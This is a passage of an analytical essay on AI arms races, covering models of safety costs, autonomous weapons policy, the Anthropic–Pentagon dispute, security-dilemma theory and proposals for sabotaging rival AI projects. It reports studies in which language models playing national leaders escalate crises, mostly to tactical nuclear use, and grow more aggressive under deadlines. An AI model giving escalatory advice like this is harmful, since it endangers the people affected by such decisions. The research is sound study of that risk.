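Accelerationists may prefer the model's second remedy, which is for every laboratory to publish its findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added and slow to the pace set by the common rule. But Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Immediate publication might end the race between American companies while giving China everything those companies had learned.

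Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for the results. Other researchers should check the figures before a government relies on them, but the main reason for caution is that so many of the inputs are assumptions.

### Does safety have to cost speed?

Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Armstrong and his co-authors subtract it from capability, Han's careful developers are slower, and Gan's laboratories use the same chips for safety and research. (Fudenberg and Koh's companies don't pay for safety at all.)

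Some safety work has made products better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, using a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The same year, Anthropic researchers found that similar training made small models worse at many tasks but improved large ones.

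One can add this to Armstrong's model by letting total safety cost a team t points of its score instead of a full point. By the same reasoning as before, the leader's safety becomes

s = Δ/(te), again capped at 1.

With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, halving t, the cost of safety, doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Once t falls to 0.2, the leader can reach total safety. Lowering t therefore has the same benefit as lengthening the lead, and both countries can have a lower t at once, while only one can have the lead.

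However, customers pay only for safety they can notice. An AI agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete files is both safer and easier to sell. Few customers will pay more because a developer spent three months checking whether its model would resist correction in a situation that has never arisen. Competition probably does the most damage to safety work that customers can't notice, which is also the work that matters most for preventing loss of control.

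Companies have also written competition into their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that its most dangerous models require. The new version lets OpenAI adjust those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The clause makes OpenAI's precautions depend partly on those of its rivals, though it is not evidence that the company has spent less on safety.

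A clause like this could also discourage rivals from cutting corners, since they know that OpenAI may do the same. The model by Han and his co-authors includes developers who start out careful and then copy their opponent's last move. These developers help keep others careful when the end of the race is far off, but make little difference when it is close.

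## The case for building military AI because rivals will

The race argument changes when the product is a weapon. A country that comes second in medical AI can still buy the medicines, but the value of a weapon depends on what the enemy has. Premise 4, that being overtaken is worse than the harms a rule would prevent, is therefore easier to believe about drones than about chatbots. Premise 3 also changes, because the rules in dispute mostly limit what a weapon may do without a person's approval, which mainly makes the weapon less effective rather than delaying it. The seven-month gap between American and Chinese frontier models also matters less, because software that recognizes a tank can run on a cheap chip inside a drone, and the side with more drones may beat the side with more advanced ones.

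"Military AI" covers several kinds of system. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyzes information and recommends targets or plans to people, who then decide. AI in nuclear command ranges from software that helps detect incoming missiles to software with the authority to launch a counterattack. A decision-support system can come close to being an autonomous weapon in practice if an officer has only a few seconds to look at each target and approves nearly all of them.

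### The argument and the people who make it

1. Rivals will build autonomous weapons whatever other countries do.
2. Machines react faster than people, so these weapons will beat weapons that wait for human approval.
3. A ban would bind only the countries that obeyed it.

Conclusion: a country that refuses to build autonomous weapons gives up its ability to deter an attack.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Eric Schmidt chaired, argued against a ban on autonomous weapons in its 2021 final report. The chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three reasons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would have to read a weapon's code at short notice, and no army would let them. Russian and Chinese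 commitments "likely would be empty ones", so a treaty would mainly put pressure on countries that obey international law.

The commission also expected future wars to "pit algorithm against algorithm", a line that The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes critically. It wanted a human commander to authorize each attack and answer for the result, but thought the machine could complete the later steps alone. It warned that if every step needed approval, commanders might turn to cruder, unguided weapons that kill more civilians. Robert Work, who led the commission with Schmidt, had earlier said that America has a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons, according to The Next Web (2021).

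*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, centers the argument on deterrence. Karp runs Palantir, which sells AI software to armies and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska works for him. They want a new Manhattan Project for military AI, and complain that the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, about 0.2 percent of its budget request. They write that adversaries will build this software "whether or not we do", and credit American military supremacy with helping to prevent another war between great powers. Their comparison with the atomic bomb has a weakness. A nuclear weapon deters because everyone knows what it does, but an enemy can't see how good a drone's software is until the fighting starts, and a country that demonstrates it earlier gives the enemy something to study.

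In a 2025 TED talk, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, imagined a surprise Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces run out of munitions within days. He proposed mass-produced autonomous weapons as the remedy. Luckey also denies that leaving AI out of a weapon makes it more ethical, and gives the example of a land mine, which can't distinguish a school bus from a tank. This second argument doesn't depend on what rivals do, because if AI did make weapons kill fewer civilians, a country would have a reason to use it against any enemy, including one with no AI.

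The Trump administration has ordered the military to act on this argument. In the AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He doesn't define alignment, which could mean making AI systems do what people intend, as AI researchers use the word, or getting departments to agree.

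The rest of Hegseth's memo suggests that he would accept the first reading as well. He tells his staff to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also requires the newest commercial models to reach soldiers within 30 days of public release. One of his seven priority projects, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Another, Swarm Forge, will pair elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI.

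This undermines part of the commission's case. The commission trusted the United States with autonomous weapons because of its careful procedures, above all a 2012 directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The commission suspected that Russia and China had nothing similar. But the directive is department policy, not a statute, so Hegseth's board could apparently waive parts of it. If the Pentagon does less testing, its weapons will differ less from the ones the commission warned about.

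### What China and Russia are building

The evidence that rivals want autonomous weapons is stronger than the evidence that China is racing to AGI. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. By 2021 China was exporting armed drones with some autonomous functions, according to the NSCAI, and the manufacturer Ziyan was advertising its Blowfish A3 as able to carry out lethal strikes on its own. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People who quote him usually leave out that he also called a monopoly undesirable and promised to share Russia's knowledge.

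China's diplomacy gives some support to the commission's fear of empty promises. In 2018 China said it favored a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined such weapons so narrowly that a system would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. China could sign a treaty with that definition and give up almost nothing. But a government may seek a narrow definition because it expects to have to comply, so China's position is poor evidence that it would break a stricter treaty.

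### Autonomy under jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that armies want autonomy mainly because drones lose contact with their pilots, more than for reaction speed. Pilots steer most small attack drones through a video link, which both armies jam. Hills and buildings also block the signal as a drone descends. Developers responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone through the last few hundred meters even if the link fails.

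Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 13 drones to hit ten targets instead of about 67. These are field estimates, and conditions vary a lot, but an army would find even half that improvement very hard to give up.

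A drone with terminal guidance isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition above, because a person still selects the target. Controlling a drone through fiber-optic cable also overcomes jamming, and it keeps a person involved throughout the flight. Russian units began flying drones that trail many kilometers of this cable in 2024, and Ukrainian units soon did the same. The cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range.

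The pressure to let drones choose their own targets is greatest far behind the front, where a drone may lose its link before the pilot has seen anything to attack. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked Russian forces on a small scale without human oversight. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets itself, using an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer. A company selling drones and an army at war both have reasons to exaggerate, and neither claim shows how often the drones choose correctly.

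Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. In Ukraine the machine's main advantage has been that it keeps working when nobody can reach it.

### A gun, a swarm and a nuclear launch

The military argument usually treats autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building them whatever the other does. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a dilemma among its 1,535 scenarios for testing AI models. A defense minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous drones and rapid deployment, and his worst outcome is to accept limits while his rival quietly speeds up. The scenario can't show that real autonomous weapons create this game, because the researchers had an AI model write it to fit the prisoner's dilemma. When they sorted real AI risks by type, those involving several parties fitted about three different games on average.

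The models' answers are a warning about decision-support systems, because ministers who relied on such advice would in effect be choosing their policy when they chose a supplier. Grok 4.1 Fast's advice to the minister was to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5's was to accept limits. Across all 490 prisoner's dilemmas, Claude's choice was the best one for both sides together 98 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for Grok.

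Three real or possible uses of AI show how much the argument depends on the weapon.

| | Time to decide | Gain from having it first | Worst likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defense gun | 2 to 7 seconds | Small | Shooting down a friendly aircraft |
| Swarm that picks human targets | Minutes or hours, unless jamming cuts the link | Possibly large, until the enemy copies it | Killing many civilians |
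| AI authority over nuclear launch | 10 to 30 minutes | Almost none if some weapons would survive an attack | Starting a nuclear war |

Since 1980, American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that fires at incoming missiles in roughly the last two kilometers of their flight. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about seven seconds, and one at three times the speed of sound in about two, so nobody could examine and approve each shot. The crew decides when to switch the gun on, and it shoots at objects, mostly over open sea. A navy would want Phalanx even if no rival ever built an autonomous weapon, because ordinary missiles are fast enough to make it necessary.

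The Pentagon's directive exempts defenses of this kind from its senior review. This weakens the commission's complaint about definitions. Governments may not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, but the Pentagon has written a rule that distinguishes guns that shoot at missiles from weapons that target people.

People move far more slowly than missiles, so the case for letting a swarm pick human targets on its own depends on the number of targets and on jamming, rather than on reaction speed. If a person takes 30 seconds to check each target, one operator needs more than eight hours to approve 1,000, but 100 operators need only five minutes, so an army with enough staff and working links could keep people in charge. The argument is strongest when those links are jammed, because a swarm that has to wait for approval is then useless. An army that had the only working swarm might also destroy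 much of its enemy's artillery in a day, so having one first could matter a great deal.

How many civilians a swarm would kill depends on where its commander sends it. Suppose its software recognizes 95 percent of fighters and mistakes 2 percent of civilians for fighters. In a town with 100 fighters and 9,900 civilians, it would attack 95 fighters and 198 civilians. At a front line with 9,900 soldiers and 100 civilians, it would attack about 9,400 soldiers and two civilians. A swarm that could kill fewer civilians than artillery at the front could therefore massacre them in the town. These numbers also leave out soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law protects and software may not recognize.

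A nuclear missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps 10 to 15 minutes. AI could decide whether to launch faster than a president, but that helps only if the country would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. A country with submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate. One that expected the first strike to kill its leaders might still want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" for that purpose, although later accounts suggest that officers in a bunker kept the final decision. The NSCAI also mentions that leaders may want automation because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out the order.

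The commission wanted the United States to declare that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China, even though nobody could verify it. It called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, but it reasoned that each country has less incentive to automate if it trusts that the others haven't. That describes a trust dilemma, in which each country will hold back if it is confident that the others will. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

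The commission therefore accepted an unverifiable promise about nuclear launch while rejecting an unverifiable treaty on autonomous weapons. The distinction is defensible, because a country would gain almost nothing by secretly letting AI launch its missiles but could win battles with swarms it had secretly built. On that reasoning, though, being unable to verify an agreement is not enough reason to reject it, and the commission's supporters also have to show that a country would gain by cheating.

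### Objections and replies

Both sides can make the same argument. In 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator program, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers. A Chinese planner who read the announcement had good evidence that America would build such weapons whatever China did, and Hegseth's memo, which mentions an "AI arms race", would have confirmed it. Proponents can answer that one country's refusal to build them wouldn't stop the other, but joint limits would remove the evidence each side relies on.

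Advantages in military AI also tend to be short-lived. The NSCAI itself calls AI algorithms "inherently transmissible" and expects makeshift autonomous weapons to use mostly commercial parts. Soldiers take apart captured drones, and fiber-optic drones spread quickly from one army to the other. A country that introduces swarms may soon face them. Still, a few months' advantage could decide a short war over Taiwan, and an enemy can copy software much faster than it can build factories for a million drones. The speed of copying is a better argument against hoping for permanent superiority than against building any autonomous weapons.

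An unreliable weapon can also hurt the army that uses it. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The commission noted that Russia had sent robotic ground vehicles to Syria that performed poorly. If a rival rushes a bad weapon into service, doing the same isn't necessarily the best response. Hegseth could reply that frightened, tired soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and that armies learn fastest by using things. But soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a flaw in a swarm's software affects every drone at once, and an enemy who discovers it can exploit it repeatedly.

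The last objection is moral. Many people think that letting a machine decide to kill a human being is like shooting prisoners, which armies may not do even when the enemy does. This objection rules out the swarm but not the gun. Luckey's reply about the land mine shows that some existing weapons are worse, but someone can oppose both. A reply that is harder to answer is that refusing to build these weapons could mean losing to a government that would do far more harm. That might be true in an extreme case, but the same reasoning would justify poison gas, which most countries have renounced even against enemies who might use it. Someone who thinks machine killing is wrong only because machines make mistakes should be willing to change their mind if the machines improve.

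### Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

The people who build AI have been arguing about this since at least 2018. That year more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to analyze surveillance images, because the results could be lethal. Google decided not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Karp and Zamiska see the protest as an example of engineers enjoying the military's protection while refusing to help it. They have an interest in the matter, since their company, Palantir, later took over much of the work. The project continued after Google withdrew, which supports a version of premise 1, although the rival that carried on was another American company.

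Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Its executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". This race argument doesn't by itself explain the change, because democracies could lead in AI while one company stayed out of weapons, particularly when others were eager to make them.

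Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is narrower, because the company wanted military business. It signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

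Dario Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons mainly concerns reliability. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he accepts the military's right to make operational decisions but thinks today's frontier models aren't reliable enough for such weapons. On that reasoning, the limit on using models in these weapons could lapse as they improve. The Pentagon objects to a supplier having any veto, because a commander needs to know before a battle what the software won't do.

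After talks collapsed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. It had normally applied this label to companies tied to foreign adversaries. American forces still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks failed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

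The department made the designation under two separate laws, and the courts have split, though neither had to decide whether autonomous weapons are a good idea. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorized (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

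Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

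Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the company's petition. He may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms of service, while the company may have been describing what it offered in the talks.

OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's position harder to understand. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its agreements with the department bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance. If so, the Pentagon has accepted very similar limits from Anthropic's main competitor, so it can hardly believe that such limits would deprive America of its deterrent.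 The two companies may enforce their limits differently, and the appeals court did give weight to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude itself. But excluding Anthropic also has a military drawback, since it denies soldiers some of the newest models, which Hegseth's strategy says they should get within 30 days.

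## Why an arms race can leave both sides less safe

The case for military AI assumes that a country makes itself safer by arming against its rival, but the rival may arm in response. In the classic account of this problem, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, even if nobody wants a war. Bars on a window alarm only burglars, but a navy strong enough to protect British shipping could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before the First World War, Britain saw the German fleet as a threat and its own as harmless, because no naval victory would bring the British army closer to Berlin. The British often forgot that their fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade.

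Jervis thought the dilemma was worst where a state would suffer most by holding back while its rival armed. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because the sea protected it, but Austria had strong neighbors and couldn't wait. Americans later disagreed in a similar way about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States was secure enough to survive a temporary Soviet lead. Its supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The argument for racing to build AGI has the same form. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and its lead of about three years didn't let it dominate the Soviet Union, though nobody knows what Stalin would have done with such a lead.

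*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* describes two conditions that ease the problem: defense has the advantage over attack, and other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Each condition may or may not hold, so there are four possible situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Most dangerous, since each side must arm and may gain by striking first | The dilemma remains, but modest arms can keep both sides safe |
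| They look different | States can signal peaceful aims, but aggressors have an edge | Safest |

AI mostly belongs in the top row. A data center that trains a chatbot could also train software for planning an invasion and would look the same from outside. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so intertwined that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognizable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. That would move AI towards the bottom row, but a state that benefits from hiding its military AI among civilian uses would have little reason to join.

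Whether AI favors attack probably depends on the kind of fighting. James Fearon guesses that on land it will help defenders, because attackers must cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting expose them. Cyberattacks could also discourage an offensive, since a general who suspects someone has tampered with his systems will hesitate to rely on them. The exception would be a country that could disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own. Biological weapons may favor attackers, because releasing a new disease could be much easier than protecting everyone from it.

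Leaders' beliefs also matter. In 1914 most European generals thought attack had the advantage and planned accordingly, but trench warfare soon showed they were wrong.

### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis used the term "spiral model" for the process in which one state's arming provokes its rival. In this model, as Charles Glaser writes in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), states "seeking only security can fuel competition and strain political relations." Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, uses "spiral" more broadly, for any conflict that feeds itself. The deterrence model assumes a rival that wants more than security and treats restraint as weakness. Writers usually illustrate the spiral model with the outbreak of war in 1914, and the deterrence model with 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia and he soon took more.

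The right policy for one kind of rival can be the worst for another. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* warns that threats can provoke hostility, while concessions can lead a state to demand more and ignore a final warning. But the same behavior often fits both models. If China builds more chip factories after Washington restricts its imports, it may be reacting to the restrictions or following a plan it already had.

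The race argument relies on the deterrence model, since it assumes that China would exploit American restraint. Beijing's emphasis on adoption and self-sufficiency looks more like a search for security than a bid for world domination. But China also claims Taiwan, which it doesn't control, so it isn't satisfied with the status quo. Washington could therefore be caught in a spiral over AGI while needing deterrence over Taiwan. If so, a single policy of either arming or restraint would be wrong for one of the two issues.

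### How a race levels off or runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, turned the spiral into equations. If x and y are two countries' stocks of arms, then in the simplest version

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g.

Each country adds arms faster when its rival has more (k) and when it has a grievance against the rival (g). It adds them more slowly when its own stock is a burden (a). If the countries are identical and k is less than a, both stocks settle at g/(a − k). If k is larger than a, the stocks grow without limit. In the table, both countries start with no arms, and a and g are set to 1.

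| Reaction to the rival (k) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 63.9 | None |

If neither country reacted to the other, both would settle at 1. At k = 0.9 they end up with ten times as many arms, and neither is ahead. A runaway race may be hard to recognize early, since the last two rows of the table differ by less than a quarter after two years.

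One country can sometimes stop a runaway race by reacting less. With a = 1, the race levels off as long as the two countries' values of k multiply to less than 1. If one country's k is 1.1 and the other's is 0.8, the first settles at 17.5 and the second at 15. The country that reacts less ends up with somewhat fewer arms than its rival, but avoids an endless race. Goodwill, which Richardson represented with a negative g, can matter even more. If both countries have k = 1.1 and g = −1 and start below 10, they disarm completely.

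The usual brake on an arms race, a, is probably weaker for AI than it was for battleships, because a battleship costs taxpayers money every year, whereas a data center can earn revenue for its owner. Still, the equations are only a rough guide. Richardson found that they fitted the military budgets of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913 very well, but those are few data points, and governments can change their minds about how strongly to respond to a rival, which a fixed k doesn't allow for.

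### From a race to a war

Richardson's equations model how large the arsenals become, but not whether anyone uses them. A race could lead to war if weapons react too quickly for people to control them. In 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, as trading programs reacted to one another. Miles Brundage fears a military equivalent, a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other before any leader understands what is happening. Hotlines would be too slow unless governments had prepared for such a case. Rendall and colleagues add that states losing ground to a rival may be the most tempted to automate their nuclear decisions.

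An arms race is also dangerous because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. If two governments estimate the balance of power differently, each may think it would win a war. A hidden cyberattack could make this worse, because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already disabled some of its weapons.

Even if Fearon is right that AI won't make a disarming attack reliable, fear of one could be dangerous. A government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable has to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and may prepare to launch sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that swarms of small drones could do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim threatens to use force. Fearon doubts that many leaders would plan a nuclear first strike in peacetime. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each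 side fears that the other is about to strike.

A country might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a permanent lead. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains this kind of war as a commitment problem. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 points. The country that is falling behind has an even chance of winning all of it in a war today but would lose 20 points to the damage, so fighting is worth 30. If it waits until its rival has superintelligence, it expects to keep only 10. Both countries would do better if the rival promised to leave it 40 and kept that promise, since the rival would get 60 without a war. But once the rival has superintelligence, nobody can hold it to the promise, so the country that is falling behind attacks now.

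Nuclear weapons make preventive war less attractive. If a war could cost 500 points, the declining country would do better to wait, even if it then lost everything. Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that America or China would start such a war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country risking annihilation over research that seems harmless. But America did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's intelligence explosion happening. An AI race seems more likely to contribute to a war through a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

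### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage costs much less than war, so it is a more tempting way to stop a rival. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to make this temptation useful. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the cold war's mutual assured destruction. Their system works like this:

1. States spy on each other's most advanced AI projects.
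2. If one state appears to be making a bid for dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, go on to attack a data center's power supply, and bomb the building as a last resort.
3. Because every state expects this, none makes the bid.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the situation already resembles this, because data centers are easy to attack. They want governments to strengthen the deterrent by explaining in advance how they would respond and by building data centers far from cities. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would notice and react.

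Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). They argue that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while nobody can say exactly when AI research becomes a bid for dominance. They also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project.

The amount of damage needed supports their doubt. An attacker would have to permanently destroy more than three-quarters of American compute to erase a seven-month lead, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of what compute is worth. Corrupting the right training run at the right moment might do much more harm with less force, but the attacker would need very good intelligence.

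Supporters of deterrence through sabotage can reply that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed. That works for nuclear weapons because an attacker who guesses wrong may lose its cities. A country that loses a data center can build another, so sabotage would have to be much more likely to succeed before the country gave up a prize as large as superintelligence. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to scatter and hide their data centers and finish as quickly as possible, which would leave their rivals knowing even less about what they were doing.

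In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sets out three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: protecting the targets, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the potential attacker. Retaliation is difficult when nobody knows who carried out a cyberattack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it.

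This is close to Jervis's advice, because a country that can survive being overtaken has less reason to panic. It also undermines Hendrycks's proposal, which depends on American data centers staying easy to sabotage. It does nothing directly to stop an American laboratory from losing control of its own AI.

### Arms races and wars since 1816

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace examined whether arms races lead to war by studying 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. He classified 28 as having followed an arms race, based on how fast both sides' military spending had been growing. Of those 28 disputes, 23 (82 percent) led to war, compared with three of the other 71 (4 percent).

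Much of this difference came from how he counted. He treated each pair of enemies in a world war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied many of the 26. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), Paul Diehl combined such cases and counted a build-up only if both sides' spending grew by at least 8 percent a year over three years. He found that only a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and that about three-quarters of the wars happened without one.

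In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared the competing methods and concluded that mutual build-ups do make escalation more likely. Her later work found that this link largely disappeared after the Second World War.

These studies all began with disputes, so they would have missed any arms race that prevented a dispute from starting. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by looking for arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not the rivals were in a dispute. They still found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

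It is much harder to show that the arms caused the wars. States also arm because they expect a war, as Britain did in the late 1930s, and British restraint would hardly have made Hitler more peaceful. Comparing only rival states helps, but the rivals that race may be the ones with the most serious disputes. These studies also measured armies and military budgets, while companies pay for most AI development. The weaker link between arms races and war after 1945 is probably the most relevant result for America and China. It is consistent with Fearon's view that nuclear weapons make great powers reluctant to fight, though there have been few wars between great powers since then to test it.

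### Wargames played by language models

AI has never advised both sides in a real crisis, so researchers have simulated some. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year Max Lamparter and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between America and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on some individual decisions.

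Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and announced its intentions. It then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

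At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or met its opponent's demands, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, as the spiral model predicts. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying for a race with an end point.

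The models may have treated the scenarios as games rather than real crises. Payne's instructions and the list of possible actions also affected the results, and 21 games among three models is a small sample. The study still gives armies good reason to test decision-support systems for a tendency to escalate before relying on them in a crisis, though it doesn't show that AI would start a nuclear war or how a president would respond to its advice.

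### The case that speed could add stability

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI, while governments are unsure how capable their rivals are. A faster transition would shorten this period. AGI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or a threat. It could be useful for both governments to use similar models, because their forecasts would be more likely to agree.

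Halving the time to AGI reduces the total danger along the way only if it less than doubles the risk per month. Brundage thinks competition already leads companies to cut corners, and the flash wars and preventive attacks he describes become more likely when capabilities change within weeks.

Kreps also assumes that governments and leading companies can see one another's progress, at least through published tests and the size of their data centers. She admits that a country that discloses its progress while its rival stays secret could be at a disadvantage. Her argument therefore supports openness more strongly than speed. For example, spy satellites dispelled the American fear of a missile gap without anyone having to build missiles faster.

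The Cold War is the best historical case for racing. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly. Someone who accepts the deterrence model can reasonably argue that American strength kept the peace. But we can't infer much about how dangerous the race was from one peaceful outcome. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the two countries would still have had about a 64 percent chance of avoiding one for 44 years. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm, which an automated system might not have done.

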